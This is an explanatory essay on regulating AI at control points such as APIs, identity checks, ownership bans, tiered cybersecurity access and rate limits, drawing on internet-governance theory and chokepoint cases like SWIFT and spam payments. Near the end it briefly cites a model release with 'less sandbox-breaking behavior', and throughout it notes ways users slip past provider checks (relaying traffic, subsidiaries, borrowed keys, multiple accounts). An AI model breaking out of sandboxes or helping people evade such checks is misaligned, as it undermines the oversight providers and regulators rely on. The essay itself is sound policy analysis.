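# Governing AI through protocols, APIs and access to computing power

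## Interfaces, protocols and the idea of regulating through them

Most people and companies that use an advanced AI model never hold a copy of it. The model runs on a company's servers, and users' software sends it requests and receives answers over the internet through a defined connection point called an interface. Governing AI through interfaces means placing rules at that point, so that whoever operates it checks who is asking, or for what purpose, and refuses when the rules require it. Lawyers and media theorists developed this idea for the internet, mostly between 1998 and 2014, and they disagreed about who ends up with the power.

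### The path of one request

A bookkeeping firm in Lisbon might use a program that drafts payment reminders. The program sends a message to an American provider, whose model writes the text. The message contains the name of the model, the instructions, the customer's details and a key, which is a long secret string that the provider issued when the firm opened its account. The firm is using an application programming interface (API), which lets software, rather than a person at a screen, use a service.

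Before the message leaves Lisbon, the program has to turn the provider's web name into a numerical address. It looks the name up in the Domain Name System (DNS), which the media theorist Alexander Galloway (2004) describes in *Protocol* as an upside-down tree. A few root servers at the top point to the machines responsible for each ending, such as ".org". Those machines point one level further down, and the last machine returns the address. The message then travels in small packets under several nested protocols, which are shared sets of rules for messages that any party may implement. HTTP formats the web request, TCP makes sure all of it arrives, and IP moves the packets from machine to machine.

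In *Internet Points of Control* (2003), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain divides a message's journey across the internet into five stages: the source, the source's internet service provider (ISP), the "cloud" where large networks hand packets to one another, the destination's ISP, and the destination. Programs now usually encrypt their messages, so the carriers in the middle can see where the packets are going but cannot read their contents.

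The provider's gateway reads the key and checks that the account is in good standing and may use the requested model. If the provider restricts service by country, the gateway also checks where the request comes from. Software may also scan the text for forbidden uses. If a check fails, the program in Lisbon gets an error message and the model never runs. Otherwise, the request reaches a data centre, where specialised chips hold the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) and compute the reply a fragment at a time. This is a hosted model, meaning that the parameters stay on the provider's side and the customer receives only output. The provider may own the chips or rent them from a cloud company, which has its own customers to check.

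The firm could also avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run, and using it on its own machines or on chips rented by the hour. It would then use the model without going through a model provider, though it may still rely on a cloud company for the chips.

Suppose the firm now wants the model to look up overdue accounts and send the reminders itself. A model cannot connect to a bank directly, but it can produce structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Software around the model, running in Lisbon or on the provider's servers, reads that text, makes the call and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the job is done. An AI system that acts through other software in this way is called an agent. The bank has its own interface and requires its own credentials. If the bank and the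 agent's software follow the same protocol for tool calls, nobody has to write a special connection between them.

Several parties along this path hold a control point, where they can observe, permit or refuse what passes: the operators of the name directory, the carriers, the model provider, the owner of the chips, whoever runs the software that relays tool calls, and the bank.

### In what sense an interface is a border

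A firm in Lisbon with an access key can use a model that runs in Virginia, while someone who lives across the road from the data centre but has no key cannot. Distance and nationality affect access only if the gatekeeper, the company or body that operates the control point, chooses or is obliged to take them into account. Interfaces also limit what an AI agent can reach. If the software around an agent connects it only to a calendar, the agent cannot move money unless it finds a fault in that software. National territory still matters because the gatekeeper has offices, staff and bank accounts that some government can reach.

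Most law, by contrast, forbids an act and punishes it afterwards, so the authorities have to learn of the offence, identify the offender and get hold of them. Zittrain found that each step is difficult online, because individuals who have received no specific threat tend to carry on as they please, identifying them takes time and money, and many live abroad. He compares this with American sales tax. A state collects it easily from a merchant, but buyers rarely pay the equivalent tax they owe on goods from an out-of-state seller whom the state cannot reach.

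A check at an interface removes most of the work of enforcing a rule, because the forbidden act fails when someone attempts it. It also removes some protections. A person who breaks an ordinary rule can argue in court that the rule did not apply or that the circumstances excused the act. Someone whose program receives an error message has no such opportunity, and may never learn who ordered the refusal. In practice, governments tend to combine the two methods by threatening to punish gatekeepers that fail to turn away users who attempt forbidden acts.

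### Rules made by design

Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University, gave an early statement of the theory in *Lex Informatica* (1998). He argued that system design, technical standards and even default settings impose rules on network users, as law does. The title plays on *lex mercatoria*, the body of custom that medieval merchants shared across borders. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand, openly recognise and encourage these technical rules, so government still had a large role. Kaminski (2023) stresses this point, noting that while much early writing described the internet as a frontier, Reidenberg took law there to be "not evadable but inevitable".

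Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard, made the idea famous with his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Grimmelmann (2005) summarizes the book as arguing that decisions about the internet's technical future will have the force of law while defying many of our assumptions about law, and calls Reidenberg its most important intellectual precursor. In a draft from the following year, *Cyberspace's Constitution*, Lessig placed architecture, the way a space is built, beside three more familiar regulators: laws, social norms and markets. All four act on the firm in Lisbon. A statute may forbid it to send its customers' data abroad, its clients may dislike letters written by a machine, and the provider's price limits how many it sends. The gateway is the architecture, and it constrains the firm even if the firm neither agrees with it nor fears the consequences.

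Lessig's essay for *Harvard Magazine*, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), explains that the internet of the 1990s was hard to regulate because TCP/IP moves data without identifying what the data are or who sent them. Lessig warned that this could change. Engineers could add one layer to certify facts about users and another to rate content, which together could make online behaviour thoroughly regulable. Companies were already building both without any government order. The API of a hosted model comes close to this prediction, since the key identifies the account and scanning software rates the request.

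The design of such layers determines what they reveal. Lessig contrasted a certificate that proves only that its holder is an adult with one that discloses everything it contains, and expected companies to build the first kind only if the market or the law gave them a reason. He argued that if government stays out, private interests take its place, so constitutional values ought to limit the products of the market as well as the acts of Congress.

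Tien, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, worried more about governments that learn to regulate through the design of technology. Norms such as privacy often develop as people use a new technology and argue about it. A government that regulates through design can alter that process before the public has debated the technology.

Reidenberg and Lessig had established that design regulates, and Zittrain asked where along the path from content to user a government should apply pressure. His test case was a Pennsylvania law of February 2002. Once the state's attorney general notified an ISP of child pornography at an internet address, the ISP had five business days to block access for people in Pennsylvania or face criminal penalties. ISPs were attractive targets because they were local, with equipment and assets inside the state's jurisdiction, and because there were few large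 ones. The top ten American ISPs took more than 66 per cent of the market by revenue at the end of 2000.

The first publicly known use of the law, against the carrier WorldCom, showed how crude the instrument was. WorldCom refused informal requests, then received a court order covering five locations. The hosts had already disabled some of them, and WorldCom blocked the remaining two for all its subscribers, saying it could not separate Pennsylvanians from the rest. Another demand concerned one user's page on a large Spanish host. Blocking the numerical address would have cut off unrelated users' pages, so WorldCom persuaded the host to remove the page instead. The judge had acted without hearing the people who ran the sites. Zittrain thought that engineers could make the approach much less crude, and that with a few adjustments it could become a comprehensive scheme of control. He also thought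 it dangerous without documented orders that people could challenge. He warned that filtering tools built for a narrow purpose in Pennsylvania would make it easier for authoritarian governments to improve their own.

Zittrain saw the least promise in controlling the source of data on the web, because sources were numerous, often anonymous and frequently abroad. With a hosted AI model, the source is one company that has an account for every customer, so it becomes the most promising point of control. Zittrain's original difficulties return with open-weight models, since many sites can hold copies and anyone can pass them on.

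### Whether protocols disperse power or hide it

Lessig argued that an internet nobody could easily control was turning into one that companies and governments could. Galloway disagreed about the starting point, arguing that control was there from the beginning because a distributed network works only if every machine follows the same protocols. He compared protocols to the rules of the road, under which drivers choose their own route but all stop at red lights. Adopting them is formally voluntary, but anyone who declines cannot connect, and he likened opposing protocol to opposing gravity.

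Galloway also denied that the internet is flat throughout. IP treats all devices as equals, but DNS is a strict hierarchy in which each branch has absolute control over everything beneath it, and nearly all web traffic must pass through DNS to reach the flat part of the network. When the FBI objected to material that The Thing, a small New York provider, was hosting for a group of artists, the telecommunications company immediately upstream took the provider's whole server offline. Galloway adds that anyone who edited the root servers could remove China from the internet within a day. This is overstated, because deleting a name would leave the machines and their numerical addresses in place, although few people know those addresses.

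Galloway's quarrel with Lessig is partly about the word "control", and Galloway concedes in a note that they study different objects. Galloway uses the word to mean standardisation, under which a message in the wrong form does not get through. Lessig uses it to mean the power to know who is sending what and to stop it. Early TCP/IP imposed a great deal of standardisation but provided little of this power. Regulating AI agents through a shared protocol requires control in Lessig's sense, which standardisation does not supply. Even if every agent used the same format for its tool calls, gatekeepers might still be unable to tell permitted calls from forbidden ones.

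Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, focused on the institutions that run protocols rather than the form of protocols. In an interview for American University's *Who Runs the Internet?* (2011), she said of these institutions' control, "It's not intentionally hidden from the public, but it is hidden." The control is also dispersed. IP Justice's *Internet Architecture as Proxy for State Power* lists domain name registrars, standards bodies, private agreements between network operators and the terms of service of companies such as Facebook and Google, all of which affect privacy or speech. This dispersal helps to hide the control, because a citizen who wants to object must first find out which body acted.

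DeNardis's best-known argument, made with Musiani in *Governance by Infrastructure* (2014), is that governments and companies have shifted from governing the internet's infrastructure to governing through it, using technical tools for purposes they were not designed for. Domain name seizure is the standard example. Musiani notes that it redirects visitors away from a whole website even when only part of the content infringes, and that alternative name registries could keep the site within reach. In a post on the LSE blogs, she explains that governments use control over infrastructure as a substitute for national content laws, which fit a global network badly.

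A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Internet protocols, power and the rebirth of the border*, argues that the early, apparently stateless arrangements also depended on a state. Engineers' committees could govern by consensus because most of the root servers, backbone companies and domain administrators were in the United States and subject to its law. Galloway's account looks for power in the protocols themselves and does not easily accommodate this dependence. The point matters for AI wherever the gatekeepers of a supposedly global service answer to one government.

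### A strong claim and a weak one

None of these texts is about AI, but they lend support to two different claims about it. The stronger claim is that AI can be regulated mainly through interfaces. Checks at the provider's gateway, at the rented chips and at the agent's connections would set the practical limits on what AI does and for whom, while courts and inspectors would mainly hold the gatekeepers to their duties. Zittrain came closest to this position in writing about the web. He expected a refined version of Pennsylvania's scheme to bring online conduct much closer to what the law required.

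The weak claim is that interfaces can support regulation that relies mainly on other tools, such as liability, licensing or criminal law. Linking each request to an account makes it easier to trace whoever broke a rule. Refusing a request stops careless users and delays determined ones, and the ordinary law deals with those who get through. Reidenberg's advice that policymakers recognise and use technical rules depends only on this weak claim.

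The refused customer in the Lisbon example shows how the strong and weak claims differ. The strong claim requires the refusal to largely prevent the customer's intended use, which it does only if the interface meets five conditions: no other route, few holders, recognition, legal reach and tolerable leakage. If the customer can download a comparable model that afternoon, the strong claim fails for that use, but the weak claim may still hold if the check catches or delays enough people to be worth having. The weak claim needs its own evidence, because even a modest check can block the wrong people or come under someone else's control.

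## What makes an interface a point of control

Most control points give their holders little power. A café with free Wi-Fi can block a website on its router, but a customer can read the same page over a mobile connection. The router is a control point but not a chokepoint, which is a control point that is hard to avoid and that few parties hold. The café's owner is still a gatekeeper. One gatekeeper may operate several control points, such as a cloud company that rents out chips and also hosts models on them.

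A technical standard is a written specification that lets products from different makers work together, and a protocol is one kind of standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) classes standards as soft law, alongside the codes of conduct and certifications that companies and associations write without a legislature. A standard can make a check possible, for example by reserving a field in every message for the sender's identity, but it stops nobody until a gatekeeper runs software that reads the field and acts on it. A government that wants to regulate through a standard therefore needs gatekeepers and a way to make them adopt it.

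### The five conditions

The strong claim for interface control is true only if all five conditions are met. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold, and the result depends on which one fails.

An interface is a point of control only if people whom the gatekeeper refuses cannot get something comparable elsewhere at a price and delay they would accept. If the other conditions hold but this one fails, the gatekeeper turns away everybody it should and the activity still carries on. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) give the example of the world oil market, where supply is so diversified that there is no single point of control.

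An interface works better as a point of control when few companies hold that kind of control, because the regulator has to find, instruct and inspect each one. If hundreds of companies hold the same kind of control point, customers drift to the laxest. Domain names had this problem in 2011, when the body that oversees them had accredited roughly 900 registrars, the companies that sell names. Anyone who wanted a name with one of the usual endings had to use a registrar, but a spammer who lost one name could buy another from a more permissive registrar, often for under a dollar.

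Recognition is the gatekeeper's ability to tell permitted users and uses from forbidden ones. Without it, a gatekeeper that everybody must use can only admit or refuse everyone. WorldCom was close to this position when it blocked addresses for its whole network because it could not identify its users in Pennsylvania. The difference also has to be visible at the interface when the request arrives, and a student's chemistry question may read exactly like a poisoner's.

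A government has legal reach if it can compel the gatekeeper to apply the rule. If only legal reach is missing, the control point still works, but it serves the interests of the gatekeeper or another government.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on the purpose of the rule as well as on the interface. Few control points stop everyone, since some people will borrow an account or find a smuggler even when ordinary users have no alternative. A rule meant to shut down sellers of fake watches can work despite some leakage, because a seller who loses 95 per cent of his card payments will probably close. But the same small leak would defeat a rule meant to keep a file secret, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it for everybody else.

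### Watching a hub and refusing its use

Farrell and Newman explain how chokepoints arise without anyone planning them. Banks and companies tend to join the network that most others already use, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can then collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either effect as a weapon against countries that depend on the network, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can exploit it, such as agencies with suitable legal powers.

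Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions were using it to send more than 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT resisted official requests for its records during the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace the financing of terrorism.

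Cutting banks off took a decade longer and required wider agreement. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring the connection became a central Iranian demand in the nuclear negotiations. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure. They also doubt that the United States could easily have prevailed against united European opposition. The second doubt looks weaker after 2018, when SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions and over the EU's objections. SWIFT said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

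The United States used the internet extensively for surveillance but rarely to deny other countries access. The National Security Agency (NSA) obtained records from technology companies and copied traffic from cables and exchange points. But American governments had few legal tools for ordering those companies to exclude other countries, and they believed that open networks helped American business and the spread of democracy.

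Both cases suggest that watching needs weaker conditions than refusing, although Farrell and Newman do not claim this as a general rule. They accept that a state's institutions may permit either without the other, and they note that European privacy law makes watching harder for European governments. The five conditions help explain the pattern. A watcher need not close every other route, since a partial record of payments still reveals who deals with whom. A watcher also need not recognise a suspicious message as it passes, because an agency can copy messages in bulk and search them later. Heavy leakage matters less for watching too, because the messages that escape do not undo what the others revealed. A refusal has to work at the moment of the request, and the person refused learns of it at once and can look for a way round. Encryption is the main exception, because a carrier can refuse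 to deliver a message it cannot read.

Refusing access can also weaken the hub. After Western governments threatened to disconnect Russia from SWIFT during the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Vladimir Putin spoke of countries setting up alternative payment systems. The dispute of 2018 led Germany's foreign minister to suggest separate European channels. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so each use of a chokepoint may encourage states to develop alternatives.

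### The banks behind the spam

Junk email is an unusually well-measured test case because researchers compared several control points in the same trade. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a bottleneck, a stage at which spammers had the fewest alternatives and, ideally, high switching costs. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software followed the links, recorded who had registered each domain name and who hosted each site, and grouped shop pages with similar code. The shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software belonged to 45 sales organisations. Most of these were affiliate programmes, which paid independent spammers a commission and handled customer payments centrally.

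The team then tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and obtained authorisation for 76. The card records identified the bank that collected the money for the seller, and only 13 banks appeared. Assuming that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, the researchers calculated that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This figure extrapolates from a few dozen orders to tens of thousands of domains, but repeat orders from the same programme led to the same bank with only two exceptions, and further orders over the next four months turned up only one new bank. Separate purchase data from Glavmed, a large pharmacy programme, also pointed to a handful of institutions, according to the security news site Krebs on Security.

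Banks were the best target because they were both concentrated and hard to replace. Domain sales were also concentrated, and a single Russian registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40 per cent of the spam-advertised domains, but a seller who lost a domain could replace it within minutes. Opening a new merchant account, which a business needs to receive card payments, took days or weeks. The old bank could also keep the money it had held back against refunds, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars.

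The law was hard to apply, and Levchenko and colleagues were unsure that selling such goods was even illegal in the countries where the banks operated. They proposed that American banks, which had issued many of the customers' cards, refuse to settle certain online payments with the banks known for this trade. In practice, the card networks' contracts made up for much of the law's limited reach. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and owners of counterfeited brands began making test purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks. The networks identified the bank behind each sale and could fine it or, as a last resort, exclude it.

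*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested the result by tracking 40 affiliate programmes over two years. It documented what it called the "decimation" of credit-card sales of counterfeit software. Pharmacies suffered less because the action against them was less careful, though some pharmacy programmes closed. In November 2011, the month Microsoft began filing complaints, one software programme told its advertisers that the bank had suddenly frozen its accounts and that it could accept no more customers for the time being. Savage (2013), an author of both studies, reproduces the notice in a set of slides.

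These closures affected the sale of goods, but much spam sells nothing directly. For this reason, and because spammers had recovered from earlier blows, Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the banks would not end spam. Sellers did adapt. A talk abstract from USENIX (2016), an association of computing researchers, describes "bullet-proof" card-processing services on which counterfeit shops had come to depend. Raising abusers' costs can still be useful. Google (2015) listed disrupted payments among its academic partners' successes, and it raised the black-market price of fake accounts by 30 to 40 per cent by studying their supply chain.

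### Two attempts to build an interface for the police

In the 1990s the American government tried to have control points built into telephone networks. Telephone companies were switching to digital equipment, and the FBI feared losing the ability to tap calls. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required the companies to build their networks so that, on a court order, they could isolate one subscriber's calls and deliver them to the police. The government could not dictate the design, and a company could comply by following the industry's published standard. The statute made the companies that controlled the networks responsible for providing access, which a standard cannot do by itself.

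The telephone service of 1994 suited this plan. Callers had no practical substitute for a telephone company, relatively few companies carried most of the calls, and all of them were subject to American law. Carriers could easily tell which calls to intercept because the court order identified the line. CALEA also required them only to make surveillance possible, so police could learn from the calls they heard even if a suspect made others elsewhere. The act exempted "information services" and did not oblige companies to decrypt what customers had encrypted. Regulators extended it in 2005 to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Many conversations have since moved to apps that encrypt them from end to end, so a tap on the line reveals little of what people say.

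The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, pursued a similar aim through encryption. The NSA designed it for telephones that scramble speech. Each chip contained a secret key, and two government offices would each hold half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key. An officer with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

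Private buyers could choose other products, and encryption without a government copy of the key was already available, some of it free. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that even people who used the chip could encrypt calls without giving the police a usable key. The receiving device tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a program could try random blocks until one passed. The chip sold poorly, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

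Clipper's problem was that people who wanted private calls had other options, and the government had no power to make them use it. The people most worth tapping also had the strongest reason to avoid it. The number of holders was not the problem, since Clipper had a single designer and two official key-holders.

### Filtering domain names

In 2011 Congress considered two bills that would have used domain name servers, an existing control point, to filter out foreign websites that infringed copyright. They were the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. PIPA would have let the Justice Department obtain court orders against internet service providers, according to Krebs on Security's *DNS Filtering Bill Riles Tech Experts, Hacktivists* (2011). When a customer asked for the address of a listed site, the provider's server would have withheld it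 and sent the customer to an official notice.

The plan met three of the conditions well. A few large providers served most American customers, the law could reach those providers, and a court-approved list of names made it easy to recognize which requests to block. Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011), in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements*, argued that the plan would fail because users had other routes. They were designers, operators and researchers of the domain name system, and they supported the bill's goal. A filter changes only the answer that one server gives. The site stays online, and users could look it up through tens of millions of other public name servers, many of them abroad.

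The engineers' evidence came from domain names that the American authorities had already seized. After the seizure of rojadirecta.com, the same service soon drew comparable traffic under a Spanish domain name, according to a public ranking, though such rankings are rough. This supports the engineers' case because a seizure disables the name for everyone and forces the site to move, while a filter affects only people who keep using their provider's server. Supporters of the bill could reply that many people never change servers, but that only supports using filters to discourage casual visitors.

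The engineers also objected to the harm the filter would do to other users. A security extension called DNSSEC lets a program verify that an answer about a name comes from the name's owner. Only the owner can sign the answer, so a program that checks signatures would have to reject a court-ordered redirection as it would a forgery. Customers who switched to unfamiliar servers to avoid the filter would expose themselves to fraud, and their providers would lose data that helps them detect infected computers.

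Wikipedia and many other sites blacked out their pages in protest on 18 January 2012, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days. The United States therefore never directly tested the prediction that users would easily get around the blocks, although other countries' experience with website blocking is relevant.

### Facebook and its outside developers

Facebook had nearly complete control over its API but still failed to control how others used the data that passed through it. In the early 2010s, the API let apps collect information about their users and their users' friends. In 2014, the company announced that it would withdraw most of this access and review apps that asked for more than basic information, giving existing apps about a year to adjust. No outside server offered the same current data, so developers who depended on it had to redesign their products or close them.

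One developer had already collected Facebook users' data and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the affair might have involved up to 87 million people. Facebook could tell from an API request which app was asking and what data it wanted, but not what the developer would do with the copy. After newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018, Facebook restricted several more of its APIs within weeks. The new limits also hampered academic researchers, and Facebook could not use them to retrieve copies that others already held.

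The company also used the interface for its own ends. In 2013 it blocked Vine, a video app owned by its rival Twitter, from the function that let users find their Facebook friends. The condition of legal reach exists because of cases like this, in which a chokepoint works as its holder intends but no public rule governs its use. Some governments have responded with laws that require companies to open such interfaces.

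### Which conditions made the difference

The table sets out how far each case met the five conditions. The entries for domain names are estimates, because the filter never operated.

| Case | No other route | Few holders | Recognition | Legal reach | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT and Iran, 2012 | Largely | One | Yes, by named bank | Yes, with the EU and US together | Yes |
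| Card payments for counterfeit software | Largely, at first | Two main networks, few willing banks | Yes, by test purchase | Yes, through contracts | Yes |
| CALEA and telephone calls | Yes in 1994, less later | Fairly few | Yes, by court order | Yes | Yes at first |
| Clipper chip | No | Yes | Weak | No duty on buyers | No |
| Filtering domain names | No | Fairly few large ones | Yes, by court list | Yes | Doubtful |
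| Facebook's API | Yes, for new data | One | Of apps, not of later uses | Mostly the company's own choice | No, for data already copied |

The clearest difference between success and failure was whether people had another route. Iranian banks, counterfeiters and telephone users in 1994 had no quick substitute for the service they depended on, while Clipper's intended customers and visitors to pirate sites did. Few holders and legal reach were not enough, since the domain name filter would have had both and its prospects were still poor. How much a gatekeeper could do then depended on how well it could recognise misuse. Test purchases let the card networks close particular accounts without disturbing honest merchants, whereas Facebook could decide who received data but had little control over what they did with it. Six well-known cases cannot establish a general law, particularly when they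 differ in so many other ways.

How quickly a blocked route can be replaced matters as much as the number of alternatives, because a route that is missing today may open later. Levchenko and colleagues saw that a modest number of test purchases could keep a blacklist of banks up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts, which they called a rare advantage for the defenders. With domain names, sellers had the advantage because they could register a new name long before a court had dealt with the old one.

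## Control over access to hosted models

If an AI provider asks only for an email address, anyone it turns away can quickly open a new account. Providers of hosted models have therefore begun to ask for credentials that are harder to replace, such as a passport or a company registration number. By late 2026 both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave customers different levels of access to the same model, depending on what they could prove about themselves.

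### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers treat AI software as a tool that people can use through an interface without having a copy, as well as information to publish or withhold. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe ones available. Developers would have to limit what the system does for users and prevent them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse engineering the software. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this best, because they give the developer more control than software running on a user's own machine.

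Shevlane saw early examples of controlled access but much room for improvement in both the interfaces and the institutions around them. The interfaces have since become far more elaborate, but companies still write most of the rules about who gets access. Withholding the parameters stops customers from copying the model, but providers still have to identify customers who would misuse it. They do this through a series of checks that begins when a customer opens an account and sometimes ends with the provider closing it.

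### Accounts, payment and identity

An account links requests to one customer, so the provider can count them, look for patterns and cut the customer off. It does not establish who the customer is. A payment card adds a little evidence of identity because a bank or card company issued it. But researchers tracing shops advertised through spam placed their orders with prepaid cards, and fraudsters use other people's cards.

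In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted its advanced models and some extra functions to show a government-issued ID from a country where it offers its API, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. One ID could verify only one organisation in any 90 days. Much of the control comes from this limit, because a person who wants fifty verified accounts at once needs fifty IDs.

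Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check for certain uses. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. If the check works, it establishes that a real person with a real document was present once, but not who will send requests later or whether the company does the business it claims. An employee may lend out an API key, or a thief may copy it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier no longer allows long-lived keys.

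The key may also belong to a business that serves thousands of others. If the firm in Lisbon bought its reminder program from a software company, the provider might see only the software company's key and know nothing about the firm. Both providers try to prevent this for their least restricted services. OpenAI forbids customers with special cybersecurity access to resell it or pass it on. Anthropic asks for a separate application for each security service that an approved customer sells, and does not yet accept products that let outsiders prompt the model themselves.

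### Location and ownership

A provider can estimate a request's origin from its internet address and compare this with the customer's billing address and the country that issued their ID. But the internet address shows only the location of the last machine to pass the request on, so a customer who relays traffic through a server in another country appears to be there.

OpenAI had never listed China among the countries its API supported, but developers there used it anyway. In June 2024 it told them it would block traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. Chinese AI companies quickly offered discounts to developers who switched. Microsoft said its service to eligible customers in China had not changed, so some developers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the absence of OpenAI's products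 had spurred the growth of Chinese models. The report did not measure this effect, and Chinese companies had other reasons to build models, but the claim fits Farrell and Newman's expectation that using a chokepoint encourages people to build around it.

Anthropic already refused service in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from such regions were still gaining access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. From September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Its main argument was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries remain under that pressure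 even when they are based abroad.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic is probably serious about the ban if it is giving up that much money, but that does not show it can enforce the ban.

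Suppose a company in Singapore applies for an account. The rule bars it if a parent company in Shenzhen owns 70 per cent of it, but not if the parent owns 45 per cent and chooses the director, even though the parent may have just as much influence. In either case the internet address is in Singapore and the ID may be genuine, so the provider has to trace the owners through company registers. Some countries keep no public register of who ultimately owns a company.

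### Different permissions for the same model

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable. When its screening software detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on its answers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic gave Mythos, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic kept this division in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

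This arrangement is a form of tiered release, in which a developer gives different groups different levels of access. Developers use it because a security engineer and a criminal may send the same question, and the provider can tell them apart only by knowing something about the sender. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked its author's work one morning and that Anthropic approved the author for the verification programme that afternoon.

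By December 2026, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme had three tiers, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, had two above ordinary use. The tiers allow work such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
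| Claude: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business verification |
| Claude: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Claude: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Detailed review together with the US government |
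| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity verification and, for individuals, a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |

OpenAI divides access most strictly for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Ordinary customers and those in Daybreak Blue get Astra with its standard safeguards, and only organisations in Daybreak Red get it with fewer refusals. In November OpenAI applied the same rule to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, though it was working on extending Astra's looser settings to Blue.

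UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* gives OpenAI's own figures for how the tiers compare on a set of advanced attack tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent of the requests. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2 per cent, so an individual researcher who passes every check for Blue gains almost nothing for this kind of work.

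Verifying applicants for an access tier confirms what they can document when they apply, but not that everyone approved will stay within the agreed work. A certificate in penetration testing is also evidence of skill, which makes a person better able to misuse an unrestricted model. Anthropic partly addresses the risk of misuse by requiring that someone with authority over the target system approve each test, but it relies on the customer to confirm that this happens.

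Anthropic has also tried limiting what a product can do instead of vetting who uses it. Claude Security, its tool for scanning code for flaws, runs on Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. A customer who can only have the model scan a code repository and read its findings has less room to misuse it than one who can ask it anything.

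### Rate limits, screening, logs and suspension

Once a customer has an account and a tier, the provider limits how many requests the customer may send, or how much text the model may process for them, in a given time. This rate limit makes bulk misuse slow and visible. It does not screen the content of individual requests, though, and a poisoner may need only one good answer. Somebody with several accounts can also avoid the limit by spreading requests among them.

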